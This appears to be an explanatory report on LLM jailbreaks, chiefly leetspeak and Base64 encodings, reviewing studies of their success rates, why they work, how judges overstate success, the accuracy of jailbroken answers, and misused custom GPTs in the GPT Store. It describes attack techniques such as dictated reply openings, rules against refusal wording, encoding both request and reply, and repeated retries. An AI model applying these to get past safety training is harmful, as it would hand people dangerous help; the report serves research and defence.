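Researchers were testing leetspeak as a jailbreak a year before GPT-4o came out. In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) tried it on GPT-4 and found that it had little effect on its own. Another encoding worked much better, mainly when they combined it with instructions about how the model should reply. They also proposed two explanations of why jailbreaks work, which help in judging what each part of Pliny's prompts may have contributed.

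### The design of the 2023 experiment

The three researchers, from the University of California, Berkeley, collected 32 requests that AI developers treated as harmful. Sixteen were the examples OpenAI used to evaluate GPT-4 in its report on the model. The researchers adapted the other sixteen from Anthropic's red-teaming records, choosing them to cover every category of harm there. Developers had used examples like these in safety training, so the models should have been well prepared to refuse them.

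Between 26 April and 6 May 2023, they sent the requests to GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude v1.3 and the less capable GPT-3.5 Turbo. They tested 30 methods, including the plain request as a baseline. The others included encodings, role-playing prompts from a website where people shared jailbreaks, rules about the style of the reply, and combinations of these. They also applied each method to a harmless question about a mythical creature. A model that could no longer answer "unicorn" probably could not process text in that form.

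The researchers read almost 3,000 replies themselves because many were encoded or garbled. They labelled each one as a refusal, a harmful answer on the right topic, or unclear. "Unclear" meant the model had misunderstood the request, as if the bakery's chatbot had been asked for the loaf recipe and given advice on slicing bread. The attack success rate is the share of the 32 requests that got a harmful answer. The researchers did not score whether the answers were correct.

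The labellers followed a fixed rubric but could see which method had produced each reply, so there is some room for bias. The models always picked the most likely next piece of text, which removes most of the randomness that affects ordinary ChatGPT users. The main weakness is the small number of requests, since each one shifts the results by about three percentage points.

### Competing objectives

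The first of the two explanations is competing objectives. Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse certain requests. These objectives are usually compatible, but an attacker can write a prompt that makes them conflict.

Suppose a customer asks the bakery's chatbot for its secret recipe and tells it to open the reply with a particular cheerful phrase.

1. The instruction about the opening is harmless. Training penalises the chatbot for refusing harmless instructions, so it writes the phrase.
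2. The chatbot chooses each new word in light of the words already on the page. In the text it learned from, a refusal rarely follows such a cheerful opening.
3. A refusal has therefore become an unlikely continuation, and the recipe a likely one.

Here the chatbot can easily read the customer's undisguised request, but the start of its own reply has made refusing harder.

Wei and colleagues tested this by changing only the instructions in the prompt. A dictated opening of this kind succeeded on 22% of requests with GPT-4, but only 6% when they replaced it with a plain greeting. Another method, which gave the model rules against the usual wording of a refusal, worked on 25% of requests, and on none when the rules encouraged apologies and warnings instead. These comparisons are fairly convincing even with so few requests, because a longer or stranger prompt alone can't explain the difference.

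### Mismatched generalization

The second explanation, mismatched generalization, is that a model can understand kinds of text that its refusal training did not cover. A model first learns from an enormous range of text, including leetspeak, ciphers and many languages. Refusal training uses a much smaller and less varied set of examples. The model may therefore learn to follow instructions in an unusual form of writing without learning to refuse harmful ones. The researchers inferred this from how the models behaved, because they could not inspect OpenAI's or Anthropic's training data.

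An encoded request has to clear two hurdles. The model must recover its meaning, and then the model must fail to refuse. If *r* is the share of requests the model understands, and *q* is the share of those that it refuses, then:

success rate = *r* × (1 − *q*)

A model that correctly decodes 90% of encoded requests and refuses 80% of those will answer 18% of the encoded requests. A heavier disguise may lower the refusal rate, because the text looks less like anything in the refusal training, but it will often lower the share of requests the model can decode too. *MetaCipher* (2025), which covers 21 ciphers and 12 models, reports that safeguards tended to catch very simple ciphers, while models had trouble interpreting very complicated ones.

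The main encoding in the 2023 experiment was Base64, a standard way to write computer data using letters, digits and a few symbols. In Base64, "bread" becomes "YnJlYWQ=". Few people can read that at sight, but software uses Base64 so widely that a large model's training data contains plenty of it.

### How leetspeak changes what the model reads

Leetspeak is much easier for a human to read, but it still changes the model's input a good deal. A program called a tokenizer first cuts the text into fragments, or tokens, and gives the model a number for each one. The tokenizer might keep a common word such as "bread" whole. It is unlikely to have a token for "br34d", so it might cut that into "br", "34" and "d". The model then gets three numbers, none of which is the number for "bread".

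The model can't tell from those numbers that a 3 looks like an *e*, so it has to rely on the leetspeak in its training text and on the surrounding words. In "How long should I bake br34d dough?", the words "bake" and "dough" leave few possibilities for "br34d" other than "bread". A capable model can therefore work out much the same meaning as it would from ordinary spelling. The question is whether it still tends to refuse requests in leetspeak that it would refuse in ordinary spelling.

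Models sometimes misread the leetspeak itself. *Quad-State Safety Evaluation of Open-Weight Large Language Models on Non-Canonical Inputs* (Maddula, 2026) describes a request containing "573p-by-573p", which is leetspeak for "step-by-step". Mistral 7B, a small model, took it as an instruction to download an image of 573 by 573 pixels. The mistake is understandable, since a number followed by "p" often refers to pixels, as in "1080p".

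Leetspeak also changes the tokens in the reply. A refusal that normally starts with "I can't" would start with something like "1 c4n'7". If refusal training did little to encourage that version, the failure would be mismatched generalization. Competing objectives could also be at work, because the demand for leetspeak is a harmless instruction about style, which the model has learned to follow. Wei and colleagues classify some demands about the form of a reply as mismatched generalization and others as competing objectives.

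### What worked in 2023

The table gives the share of the 32 requests that got a harmful answer in the experiment by Wei and colleagues.

| Method | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 3% | 0% | 3% |
| Request in leetspeak | 9% | 0% | 6% |
| Request in Base64 | 9% | 0% | 0% |
| Reply in Base64 | 6% | 3% | 0% |
| Request and reply in Base64 | 34% | 38% | 3% |
| Dictated opening | 22% | 0% | 28% |
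| Rules against refusal wording | 25% | 16% | 28% |
| Best combination against GPT-4 | 94% | 81% | 3% |
| At least one method | 100% | 100% | 100% |

With GPT-4, leetspeak succeeded on three of 32 requests and the plain version on one. That difference is too small to show that leetspeak helped. If leetspeak made no difference on average and only two results changed, both changes would favour leetspeak one time in four by chance. Three successes in 32 are also compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 2% to 25%. Claude refused all 32 leetspeak requests, which is compatible with a true success rate as high as 9%.

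GPT-4 refused 84% of the leetspeak requests, and only 6% of its replies were unclear. It could evidently read most of the requests, so its refusal training carried over to leetspeak.

The test used a mild version of leetspeak that replaced four vowels with similar-looking symbols and shortened a few common words. A heavier version might have worked better, or it might have confused the model. Removing all the vowels, a cruder way to disguise a word, succeeded on 16% of requests with GPT-4.

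The study's Base64 results come closest to the four-way test suggested earlier for GODMODE GPT. With GPT-4, the attack succeeded on one request when nothing was encoded, three when only the request was encoded, two when only the reply was encoded, and eleven when both were encoded. Claude's results followed a similar pattern, with zero, zero, one and twelve successes in the same order.

Wei and colleagues think that the first words a model writes help determine whether it refuses, which would explain why it matters that both the request and the reply are encoded. One of their examples fits this explanation. When GPT-4 received an encoded request and was free to answer normally, it decoded the request, repeated it in English and then declined. Its refusal training covered the English version, which a model that has to reply in Base64 never writes.

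They also concluded that encoding the request mattered more than encoding the reply. The evidence is thin. With GPT-4 the difference depends on a single request, and with Claude encoding the reply mattered more.

The best combination used Base64 and several instructions about the content and form of the reply, but not leetspeak. It succeeded on 94% of requests with GPT-4. To check that they had not simply tuned their attacks to the original 32 requests, the researchers tried the best three attacks on another 317 written by GPT-4, which they had not seen while designing the attacks. The same combination succeeded on 93% of those.

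### What the figures can say about Pliny's jailbreaks

The 9% figure does not measure how well the launch-day prompt worked. Wei and colleagues put leetspeak in the request and left the model free to answer normally, whereas Pliny told the model to answer in leetspeak and specified the form of the reply. The models also differed, and OpenAI had a year between the two to improve its refusal training.

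The 2023 methods that controlled the reply most resemble parts of the launch-day prompt. With GPT-4, an encoded reply succeeded on 6% of requests, a dictated opening on 22%, and two sets of style rules on 22% and 34%. If GPT-4o behaved at all similarly, the dictated form probably contributed more to the jailbreak than the leetspeak did. However, this guess could be badly wrong, because the Base64 results show that two weak methods may be strong together.

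The comparison with Base64 is also loose. Leetspeak looks more like ordinary English, which may make it easier for a model to recognise a request it should refuse, or to switch to a normal refusal halfway through a word. But a model is also less likely to make mistakes when writing it.

The closest match to GODMODE GPT is the version with Base64 in both the request and the reply, since the screenshot showed altered spelling in both. That version's 34% result makes it plausible that the spelling contributed to the jailbreak, but does not show that it did.

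The 2023 results also bear on whether GODMODE GPT's instructions worked better because they were in the system prompt. Wei and colleagues tested one role-playing text in both the user's message and the system prompt. GPT-4 refused every request when the text was in the user's message, but gave harmful answers to 53% when it was in the system prompt. The same change raised GPT-3.5's rate of harmful answers from 66% to 88%.

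This text differed from Pliny's, and the researchers controlled the whole system prompt, while the builder of a custom GPT writes only part of it. Still, a rise from zero to 53% is far too large to be due to chance. It suggests that a jailbreak could work much better in a custom GPT than in an ordinary chat, at least with the GPT-4 of 2023. If GPT-4o shared this weakness, GODMODE GPT may have been more effective as well as more convenient.

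In *Plentiful Jailbreaks with String Compositions*, Huang (2024) tested GPT-4o with 20 encodings, including leetspeak. Many did poorly on their own, but when Huang tried 25 random combinations of encodings on each request, at least one combination worked for 88% of requests. An attack with only about an 8% chance of success on each independent try would also reach 88% after 25 tries.

Huang's result shows that GPT-4o was still vulnerable to the general approach of encoding text in the months after Pliny's jailbreaks. It also supports Pliny's remark that a jailbreak that seems to have stopped working may only need a few retries or small changes. Making 25 attempts by hand in ChatGPT would be tedious, but a short program could do it in minutes.

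### Leetspeak on small models

In October 2026, Maddula published the largest direct test of leetspeak covered here. It used five small models with downloadable weights, from the Gemma, Llama and Mistral families. None is a close substitute for GPT-4o. Maddula had a language model write 300 harmful requests, used a simple program to put each into seven forms, and sent every version to every model.

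The models gave harmful help on 22.87% of the requests in plain English and 2.40% in leetspeak. Most of the drop came from the models misreading the requests, which they did with 36.47% of the leetspeak versions and 0.27% of the plain ones. They also handled a smaller share of the requests safely in leetspeak than in plain English.

Maddula also compared the replies to each request in plain English and in leetspeak. Of the 343 requests that got harmful help in plain English, 242 were misunderstood in leetspeak, 67 got safe replies and 26 still got harmful help. The replies to the remaining eight were too garbled to classify.

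In these tests, leetspeak rarely worked as a jailbreak, in the sense of turning a failed request into a successful one. Of the 36 harmful answers to leetspeak requests, 26 were to requests that had already succeeded in plain English. The other ten were new successes among the 1,157 cases where the plain request had failed, a rate of less than 1%. Maddula sampled each reply only once, with some randomness, so a few of the ten may have been luck.

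The test has several limitations. The leetspeak requests also contained emojis, though emojis alone had little effect on the overall rate. Mistral 7B gave harmful help with 91% of the plain requests, and it accounts for most of the starting figure and therefore much of the fall. The automated judge labelled replies as misunderstandings more readily than a human checker did, so the true share of misunderstandings may be somewhat lower.

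GPT-4o would presumably have misread far fewer of these requests, but the test still suggests that odd spelling doesn't jailbreak every chatbot. With a weak model, an attacker who switches to leetspeak may lose more from misread requests than they gain from fewer refusals.

### Whether more capable models are more exposed

Wei and colleagues raised the concern in 2023 that improving weak models might make them easier to jailbreak, because they may be partly protected by their failure to understand encoded requests. Their best evidence was GPT-3.5's inability to read Base64. When they encoded both the request and the reply, 91% of GPT-3.5's replies to harmful requests were unclear, and it could not answer a harmless question either. GPT-4 answered the harmless question correctly and gave no unclear replies to the harmful requests.

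GPT-3.5 apparently understood only three of the 32 encoded requests, of which it refused two and answered one. GPT-4 understood all 32, refused 21 and answered 11. Each model therefore answered about a third of the requests it understood. Three requests are far too few to measure GPT-3.5's refusal rate, but the pattern fits the explanation that GPT-4 was more exposed simply because it could read more of the requests. In the formula above, *r* rose and *q* stayed about the same.

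Chu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Comprehensive Assessment of Jailbreak Attacks Against LLMs*, found a similar difference with 160 other questions. In plain text, GPT-3.5 gave prohibited answers to 44% of the questions, GPT-4 to 38% and Llama 3 to 39%, partly because the set included topics such as political campaigning that models often discuss freely. Base64 lowered the rate to 14% for GPT-3.5 and zero for Llama 3, but raised it to 49% for GPT-4. Chu and colleagues describe GPT-4's wider ability as both a strength and a weakness.

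These results don't show that GPT-4 was easier to jailbreak in general. In the 2023 experiment, two popular role-playing prompts each succeeded on 97% of requests with GPT-3.5, but on 75% and 50% with GPT-4. Leetspeak doesn't fit the worry particularly well either, because GPT-4's greater ability made little difference. GPT-3.5 could already read leetspeak and refused 91% of the requests written in it.

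### Whether scale alone will help

Wei and colleagues went further and argued that making models larger and training them on more data would not by itself get rid of either weakness. For competing objectives, they pointed to the way OpenAI had trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of GPT-4. In simplified form, that training tried to maximise:

reward − *β* × (drift from the earlier model) + *γ* × (skill at predicting ordinary text)

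The reward is higher for replies that people prefer, including suitable refusals. The other two terms keep the model close to what it had already learned, and the developer chooses their weights, *β* and *γ*. Refusing where ordinary text would have continued can therefore lower the model's score on the second or third term. A larger model still faces this trade-off, because it comes from the training objective. The researchers suggested that developers might have to include human values in the earliest stage of training instead of adding them later.

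In their account of mismatched generalization, a larger model learns to read more kinds of text, but nothing guarantees that its refusals will extend to all of them. Their example was ROT13, a cipher that moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet. GPT-4 could not follow it reliably, and 62% of its replies were unclear. They thought GPT-5 might manage it. Each new form of writing a model learned to read would be another that attackers could try and developers would have to cover.

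Later work supports the claim about reading. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 could decode several ciphers that the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 could not. They class leetspeak as an easy one. Their tests measured how well jailbroken models answered exam-style questions, so they show that *r* rises with ability, but not how *q* changes.

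Some weaker evidence addresses whether models act on what they decode. In *Unvalidated Trust*, Schwarz (2025) tested four models, including GPT-4o, with harmless stand-in content. Models that were better at recovering a disguised meaning could also be more likely to act on it, though Schwarz reports exceptions.

The strongest evidence that capability can help a model resist jailbreaks comes from attacks in ordinary language. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) had language models try to jailbreak one another in more than 600 pairings. More capable targets were generally harder to break, and success fell sharply once the target was more capable than its attacker. They therefore expect human jailbreakers to become less effective as models become more capable.

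Panfilov and colleagues did not test encodings. Their attackers relied on persuasion, role play and gradual escalation, and a more capable target is more likely to recognize what such an attacker is trying to do. Capability was also not the only factor. Four early Llama models resisted attacks much better than their general ability predicted, which the researchers attributed to heavy safety training.

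*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) tested 7,826 harmful requests in six fixed disguises and templates, including Base64 and character ciphers. Of the 46,956 attempts on each model, 80 (0.17%) succeeded with Claude Opus 4.8 and 17 (0.04%) with Claude Fable 5. An attempt counted as a success only if at least four of five judge models classified the answer as harmful.

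Franco pools the encodings with role play and other templates, and does not list leetspeak among them. The totals still set an upper limit on each method's success rate. If a single method had produced every success against Opus 4.8, it would have worked on 80 of 7,826 requests, or about 1%. The limit for Fable 5 is about 0.2%. Base64 worked on 34% of requests against GPT-4 in 2023. That test used different requests and looser labelling, but those differences can't plausibly explain such a large gap.

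A model can be very good at reading encoded text and still refuse nearly all harmful requests written in it. This contradicts the simple worry that more capable models are always more vulnerable. It does not refute the claim that scale alone is insufficient, because Anthropic did not rely on scale alone. Franco credits safety training for the refusals, although an outside test can't separate its effect from that of other safeguards.

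Newer models did not always resist attacks better, either. Franco ran two kinds of attack, persuasion and an automated search for better prompts, on Fable 5 and its successor, Fable 5.1. The attacks succeeded 8.19% of the time against Fable 5.1, three times the 2.72% rate against Fable 5. Franco also used a different attacking model for Fable 5.1, which may explain part of the increase.

Results on other developers' models are mixed. *MetaCipher* reports that models trained to reason before answering resisted ciphers better than others, but at least one of its 21 ciphers still worked on 45% of requests with the most robust of these models, and on more than 93% with every model without this training. *Exposing LLM Safety Gaps Through Mathematical Encoding* (Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita, 2026) found that superficial mathematical disguises barely raised the success rate, while deeper rewriting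 raised it much more. It also found that GPT-5 resisted better than older models, while Gemini 3 Flash showed no such improvement.

Low rates for well-known disguises may also be a poor guide to unfamiliar ones. *Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning* (2026) presents examples of successful cipher attacks on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.5. The examples don't show how often such attacks succeed, but they fit the 2023 argument better than Franco's figures do. Developers can train a model to refuse harmful requests written in Base64 or leetspeak once they know people use them, but a capable model can also learn a new code from the prompt itself.

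## Whether jailbroken answers are correct and useful

Futurism's tests of GODMODE GPT and the 2023 experiment by Wei and colleagues showed that jailbroken chatbots answered prohibited questions, but did not show that the answers were correct.

Suppose a customer gets past the refusals of the bakery's chatbot and asks for the recipe for the house loaf. The chatbot might give the real recipe, the real recipe with the wrong amount of salt, a generic recipe for white bread, or a few paragraphs on the history of sourdough. The customer wanted only the first, but a judge that checks only for refusals would count all four as successes.

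### How judges overstate success

The crudest judge is a keyword search that counts any reply as a success unless it contains a phrase that often appears in refusals, such as "I'm sorry".

Yong and colleagues reported that translating requests into Scots Gaelic worked on GPT-4 43% of the time, and they printed the start of an answer that looked like real instructions. For *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) sent GPT-4 the same request, read the full replies and found only vague steps that would have suited almost any building project.

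Their alternative, StrongREJECT, has 313 prohibited requests in six categories. They picked requests that leading models refused but that a person with internet access could answer well within an hour. A language model then judges whether each reply is a refusal, how specific it is and how convincing it is. The last two ratings run from 1 to 5, and the researchers rescale them to run from 0 to 1:

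score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

A refusal therefore scores zero. A bread recipe that the judge finds completely convincing (1) but only moderately specific (0.5) scores 0.75.

To check the StrongREJECT judge, the researchers paid five people to rate replies from the point of view of someone seeking harmful help, and told them to look up facts. Across 1,361 replies, keyword matching gave scores that averaged 0.48 higher than the human ratings on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.01 higher for StrongREJECT. With GPT-3.5, the keyword-matching ranking of jailbreaks had a correlation of −0.39 with the human ranking, so the methods it ranked highly tended to be those that people rated poorly.

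StrongREJECT is a large improvement, but it does not directly test correctness. A wrong answer can be specific and convincing, and a judge that lacks the right answer may miss the mistake.

Souly and colleagues also tried 37 jailbreaks on GPT-4o. Most averaged below 0.3, and the best single method averaged 0.74. Using the highest-scoring method for each request raised the average to 0.95. Someone prepared to try many jailbreaks could therefore get a detailed, plausible answer to almost any request on the list, although the list left out questions that were hard to answer.

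Judges can disagree even more about disguised requests. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) ran eight attacks on three small models and scored the replies with three judges. The table shows the share of requests each judge counted as successes, for the plain requests and for three of the attacks.

| Method | Keyword matching | Trained classifier | StrongREJECT criteria |
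|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 13% | 1% | 8% |
| Translation into less common languages | 96% | 63% | 3% |
| Science-fiction story | 66% | 0% | 37% |
| Persuasion | 62% | 7% | 53% |
| Average of all eight attacks | 68% | 20% | 27% |

Translation ranked best of the eight attacks when scored by keyword matching, but worst by the StrongREJECT criteria, where it did no better than simply asking. The researchers read 50 of one model's replies to the translated requests and found that 31 just translated the request back into English. Leetspeak could have the same effect, with a chatbot rewriting the question in ordinary spelling instead of refusing or answering it.

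Nguyen and colleagues had no independent set of correct labels, so the table shows how much the judges disagree but not which one is right. The classifier gave translation far more credit than the StrongREJECT criteria did and gave the science-fiction story none, so it was not consistently stricter or more lenient.

### A worked example: 62.3% or 7.1%

*Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (Niloy and Rahaman, 2026) tested seven small open-weight models, each with 50 requests disguised using leetspeak, Base64, ROT13, pig Latin, separated letters or foreign languages. Another language model classified the 350 replies as harmful, partly harmful, refusals or confused.

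The judge rated 62.3% of the replies (about 218) as harmful or partly harmful, the highest rate among the five kinds of attack tested. Only 7.1% (about 25) were fully harmful. The other 193 or so gave incomplete detail or came with heavy caveats. A reply from the bakery's chatbot that listed flour, water and salt but no quantities might well have been among them.

Which percentage to report depends on the purpose. A developer measuring how often a model fails to refuse might use 62.3%, while someone estimating how often an attacker gets usable instructions should start from 7.1%.

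Both figures are provisional. Niloy and Rahaman had not validated the judge against human labels, and a preliminary check by a non-expert found much lower rates of harm. The judge received only the first 500 characters of each reply, so it could have missed a later refusal or the only useful part of an answer. The judge was Phi-4, one of the seven models under test, so it graded its own replies as well as those of the other models. The researchers had already seen the judge's results when they decided to count partly harmful replies.

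Their simpler judge, which checked for refusal phrases and very short replies, missed refusals in which words like "can't" had a curly apostrophe, because its list contained only straight ones. At least 80 of the 472 successes it counted, across all five kinds of attack, were such refusals. This error helped make Llama 3.1 look much easier to jailbreak than Llama 3, with success rates of 40.8% and 16.8%. Under the main judge, the rates were 18.4% and 17.2%.

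These results say little about leetspeak in particular, because Niloy and Rahaman combined it with the other disguises.

### The jailbreak tax

Some jailbroken answers are poor because the model lacked the information to answer correctly, and others may be poor because the jailbreak itself made them worse.

Souly and colleagues tested the quality of jailbroken answers in two ways that kept refusals from affecting the results. They sent jailbroken versions of the harmful requests to Dolphin, a model trained not to refuse, and jailbroken versions of 171 harmless exam questions to GPT-4o. In both tests, the jailbreaks that best prevented refusals in ordinary models tended to produce worse answers. However, the researchers measured refusals by keyword matching, so a jailbreak that turned replies into gibberish would have appeared to prevent refusals. This may explain part of the pattern.

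Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, used questions with answers that are easy to check. They took school maths problems and multiple-choice biology questions, and made Llama 3.1 models refuse them, either with an instruction in the system prompt or through extra training. They then applied eight kinds of jailbreak and marked the answers. The jailbreak tax is the share of the model's original accuracy that is lost:

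tax = (original accuracy − jailbroken accuracy) / original accuracy

The jailbroken accuracy covers only the questions that the model answered, so refusals do not add to the tax.

The medium-sized Llama model originally got 94% of the maths problems right. One jailbreak, in which a second language model keeps rewriting the request until it gets an answer, cut this to about 8%, a relative drop of 91%. The largest drop across all the tests was 92%. Other jailbreaks reduced accuracy little or not at all, and a high success rate at getting past refusals did not predict a small drop in accuracy.

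The wrong answers were not always easy to spot. In one example, the jailbroken model showed detailed working for a problem about a worker's pay and arrived at 7 kilograms of cargo, when the correct answer was 20.

A model told to refuse maths may not behave like one trained to refuse dangerous requests. For a more realistic test, Nikolić and colleagues reworded maths problems to mention sensitive subjects, so that Claude 3.5 Haiku's existing safety training made it refuse most of them. Two of the jailbreaks got answers more than 99% of the time. Accuracy was up to 26% lower than on similar problems about unicorns and magic potions.

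The largest drops in accuracy came from an attack that rewrote the question, which can lose or change information needed for the answer. Such drops probably do not apply to Pliny's jailbreaks, since nothing in the accounts of GODMODE GPT suggests that it altered users' questions. GODMODE GPT kept its jailbreak in the system prompt. In the main tests, adding an instruction there did not reduce accuracy, but that instruction only had to cancel an earlier instruction not to answer.

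### Accuracy in encoded text

Nikolić and colleagues did not test ciphers or leetspeak, but Zhu and colleagues did in a 2026 study of Claude models. They applied 28 jailbreaks, 19 of them ciphers, to five sets of harmless science questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its accuracy, while the more capable Claude Opus 4.6, at its highest thinking setting, lost 7.7%. On the set that needed the most reasoning, Haiku's score fell from 64.6% to 39.1%, and Opus's from 92.4% to 87.3%.

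They describe leetspeak as "effectively solved" by the more capable models, which could read it with little loss of accuracy. The test included a jailbreak labelled "Pliny Godmode", but the label refers to a separate 2024 post by Pliny, so its inclusion should not be taken as a test of GODMODE GPT or the launch-day prompt.

These findings seem to conflict with those of Nikolić and colleagues, who found that the jailbreak tax was about as high for the largest Llama model as for the smaller ones. The choice of jailbreaks may explain much of the difference. A model that is better at decoding can recover the whole question from a cipher, but it cannot restore a detail that another model removed while rewriting the question. Zhu and colleagues also tried ten ways of asking for each answer and reported the best result, which favours models that can use detailed instructions.

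A model may read leetspeak well but still reason poorly when it has to reply in it. Zhu and colleagues cite work by Guo and colleagues, who found that models reason poorly when they have to write out their working in a cipher, even one they can translate accurately. The launch-day prompt required GPT-4o to answer in leetspeak, and the model had no separate thinking stage for working out the answer first. It could probably still recall simple facts correctly, but it may have made more mistakes in calculations or long procedures.

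Leetspeak also makes quantities harder for a person to read. In "4dd 10 g 54l7" ("add 10 g salt"), the 10 is a number, while the 4, 5 and 7 stand for letters. A reader can work that out in a short recipe, but in long instructions with many measurements, a misreading could matter.

### Whether the information was already online

Even a correct answer may give an attacker little if they could easily have found it elsewhere, a point BGR's writer made about GODMODE GPT. The StrongREJECT researchers deliberately chose 313 requests that a non-expert could answer within an hour, so a high score on that test cannot show that a jailbreak gives people anything beyond what is already on the web.

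The main reply is that a chatbot saves effort. It can gather scattered information into one answer, explain unfamiliar terms, adapt instructions to what the user has and answer follow-up questions. A baker whose dough failed to rise won't find out why from a published recipe, but a chatbot can suggest reasons and ask about the yeast. A person who would have given up after an hour of searching might keep going with this help.

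That help is worth less if the answers are unreliable. Beginners have the most to gain from a chatbot's explanations but are the least able to notice a missing step or a wrong quantity.

Settling whether jailbroken answers are correct and useful requires comparing people who have the chatbot with people who have only the internet. OpenAI did this for GPT-4o, but only for biological threats. It randomly assigned experts and novices to answer questions with the internet, with GPT-4o, or with a research version of GPT-4o trained to answer without refusing. The research version is a good stand-in for a jailbreak that always works and never makes the answers worse. OpenAI rated GPT-4o as low risk in this area, which suggests that even such a jailbreak would not have made it a serious biological danger.

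OpenAI stood to benefit from that result, and it does not apply to everything people asked GODMODE GPT. Making an illegal drug or hotwiring a car is much easier than creating a biological weapon, so modest help could make more difference. For such requests, the argument that the information was already online is plausible but largely untested.

### OpenAI's risk ratings

In its August 2024 system card, OpenAI rated GPT-4o medium risk overall because of its persuasion rating, which it called borderline. It rated the model low in the other three areas. GPT-4o's text was no more persuasive than professional human writing overall, but it was more persuasive in three of twelve comparisons.

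GPT-4o's low cybersecurity rating is relevant to the screenshot about malware. OpenAI gave the model 172 hacking challenges, with ten attempts at each. It solved 19% of the high-school-level challenges, none at college level and 1% at professional level. A jailbreak could not have given users hacking skills the model lacked, but it could still have helped a beginner with simple code.

OpenAI has rated later models much higher. In July 2025 it treated ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that could carry out tasks on a computer, as High for biological and chemical risk, the first OpenAI product with that rating. The rating means that a model can give novices meaningful help in creating known threats (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI chose it as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm.

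By August 2026, OpenAI was treating the models in ordinary ChatGPT, including the default for free users, as High for cybersecurity and for biological and chemical risk. In September it released GPT-6 Astra, its first model to reach the top level, Critical, for cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the model can find unknown flaws in well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

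For models with these ratings, OpenAI can no longer argue, as it could for GPT-4o, that they lack the abilities needed for catastrophic misuse.

### Whether GODMODE GPT caused any harm

There seems to be no public record of an injury, crime or cyberattack linked to GODMODE GPT. BGR and Tom's Hardware described its answers but did not report anyone acting on them. In a version of their paper released after the takedown, Souly and colleagues wrote that, as far as they knew, jailbreaks in general had so far caused only minor damage to technology companies' reputations.

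Records of later jailbreaks also tend to describe what the model answered, without reporting what happened afterwards. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1238* covers an NBC News test in which reporters used a publicly documented jailbreak to get instructions for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons from several newer OpenAI models. The entry records that the safeguards failed but does not mention anyone being hurt.

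The lack of a known case is only moderate evidence that GODMODE GPT did no harm. It was online for a few hours, which limited how many people could use it, but anyone who committed a crime with its help had good reason to keep quiet. Investigators would have needed that person's chat history, from their device or from OpenAI, to link the crime to GODMODE GPT.

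## Jailbroken and rule-breaking custom GPTs in the GPT Store

Journalists heard about GODMODE GPT because Pliny announced it on X. Other builders put rule-breaking custom GPTs in the GPT Store without announcing them, so outsiders could find them only by searching. In 2024, Shen and colleagues carried out the first large-scale search and found about 2,000, including one with "JAILBROKEN" in its name that stayed online for more than six weeks.

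### How GPTracker searched the store

The store's home page showed only about 200 GPTs. To find the rest, Shen and colleagues built GPTracker, a program that entered the 10,000 most common English words into the store's search box and saved the public details of every GPT that came up. They ran it 16 times, every two weeks from 26 March to 23 October 2024. If a GPT from an earlier round no longer came up, the program opened its link to check whether it was still there. By the last round it had collected 755,297 GPTs.

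The researchers counted a GPT as misused if its name, description or conversation starters openly broke OpenAI's rules. They used those rules to list prohibited uses, such as fraud, malware and hate speech. They left out legal, financial and medical advice because OpenAI's policy on it had become unclear.

They then narrowed down the 755,297 GPTs in two stages. First, GPT-4o mini, a smaller and cheaper version of GPT-4o, read each GPT's public details and gave it a risk score from 0 to 1 for each prohibited use. The researchers averaged the scores from three runs, and 3,166 GPTs reached the cut-off of 0.70. Two of the researchers then read all of these and kept only the GPTs they both judged to be misused. This removed false alarms such as scam detectors and fictional games, and left 2,051 GPTs, about one in 370 of the original total.

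The 2,051 GPTs are probably nearly all real cases of misuse, because two people checked each one. The figure is less reliable as a total for the store. The researchers also read 120 GPTs chosen at random from those scored as harmless, and found no misuse. But a sample of that size could contain no misused GPTs even if the true rate were as high as about 2.5%, which would mean more than 18,000 missed GPTs across the whole collection.

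The scoring also missed some jailbreaks. The researchers searched the GPTs below the cut-off for the word "jailbreak" and found four more misused ones, three of which had scored 0.69.

An earlier and much smaller study points to a higher rate. Su, Zhao and colleagues reviewed 1,000 GPTs by hand for *GPT Store Mining and Analysis* (2024) and identified eight as misused, according to Shen and colleagues. That rate, 0.8%, is about three times the GPTracker rate and would mean roughly 6,000 misused GPTs in a store of this size. With only eight cases, though, the true rate could be from about 0.35% to 1.6%. The two teams may also have defined misuse differently. Su and colleagues searched for "girlfriend" and found several chatbots that openly offered romantic companionship, which OpenAI's policy banned.

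### What the rule-breaking GPTs were for

The table shows how Shen and colleagues classified the 2,051 GPTs and the average number of conversations per GPT of each type. Some GPTs broke more than one rule, so the GPT counts add up to more than 2,051.

| Prohibited use | GPTs | Average conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Illegal activity | 710 | 361 |
| Fraud | 544 | 578 |
| Economic harm | 338 | 172 |
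| Pornography | 174 | 521 |
| Physical harm | 156 | 57 |
| Malware | 148 | 252 |
| Hate speech | 123 | 129 |
| Privacy violation | 50 | 116 |
| Political lobbying | 26 | 59 |
| Government decisions | 8 | 95 |

Many of these GPTs dealt with less dangerous subjects than napalm and methamphetamine. The "economic harm" category includes gambling, and the typical words in that group were about sports betting. The "fraud" category includes academic dishonesty, and many of the GPTs in it rewrote AI-generated text to evade detection software.

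One of these rewriting tools was by far the most popular misused GPT, with about 300,000 conversations and a worldwide rank of 18th in the store's writing category. The 2,051 GPTs averaged 361 conversations each, or about 740,000 in total, so this one accounted for roughly 40% of them. Most of the others had few users, and 68% had no reviews.

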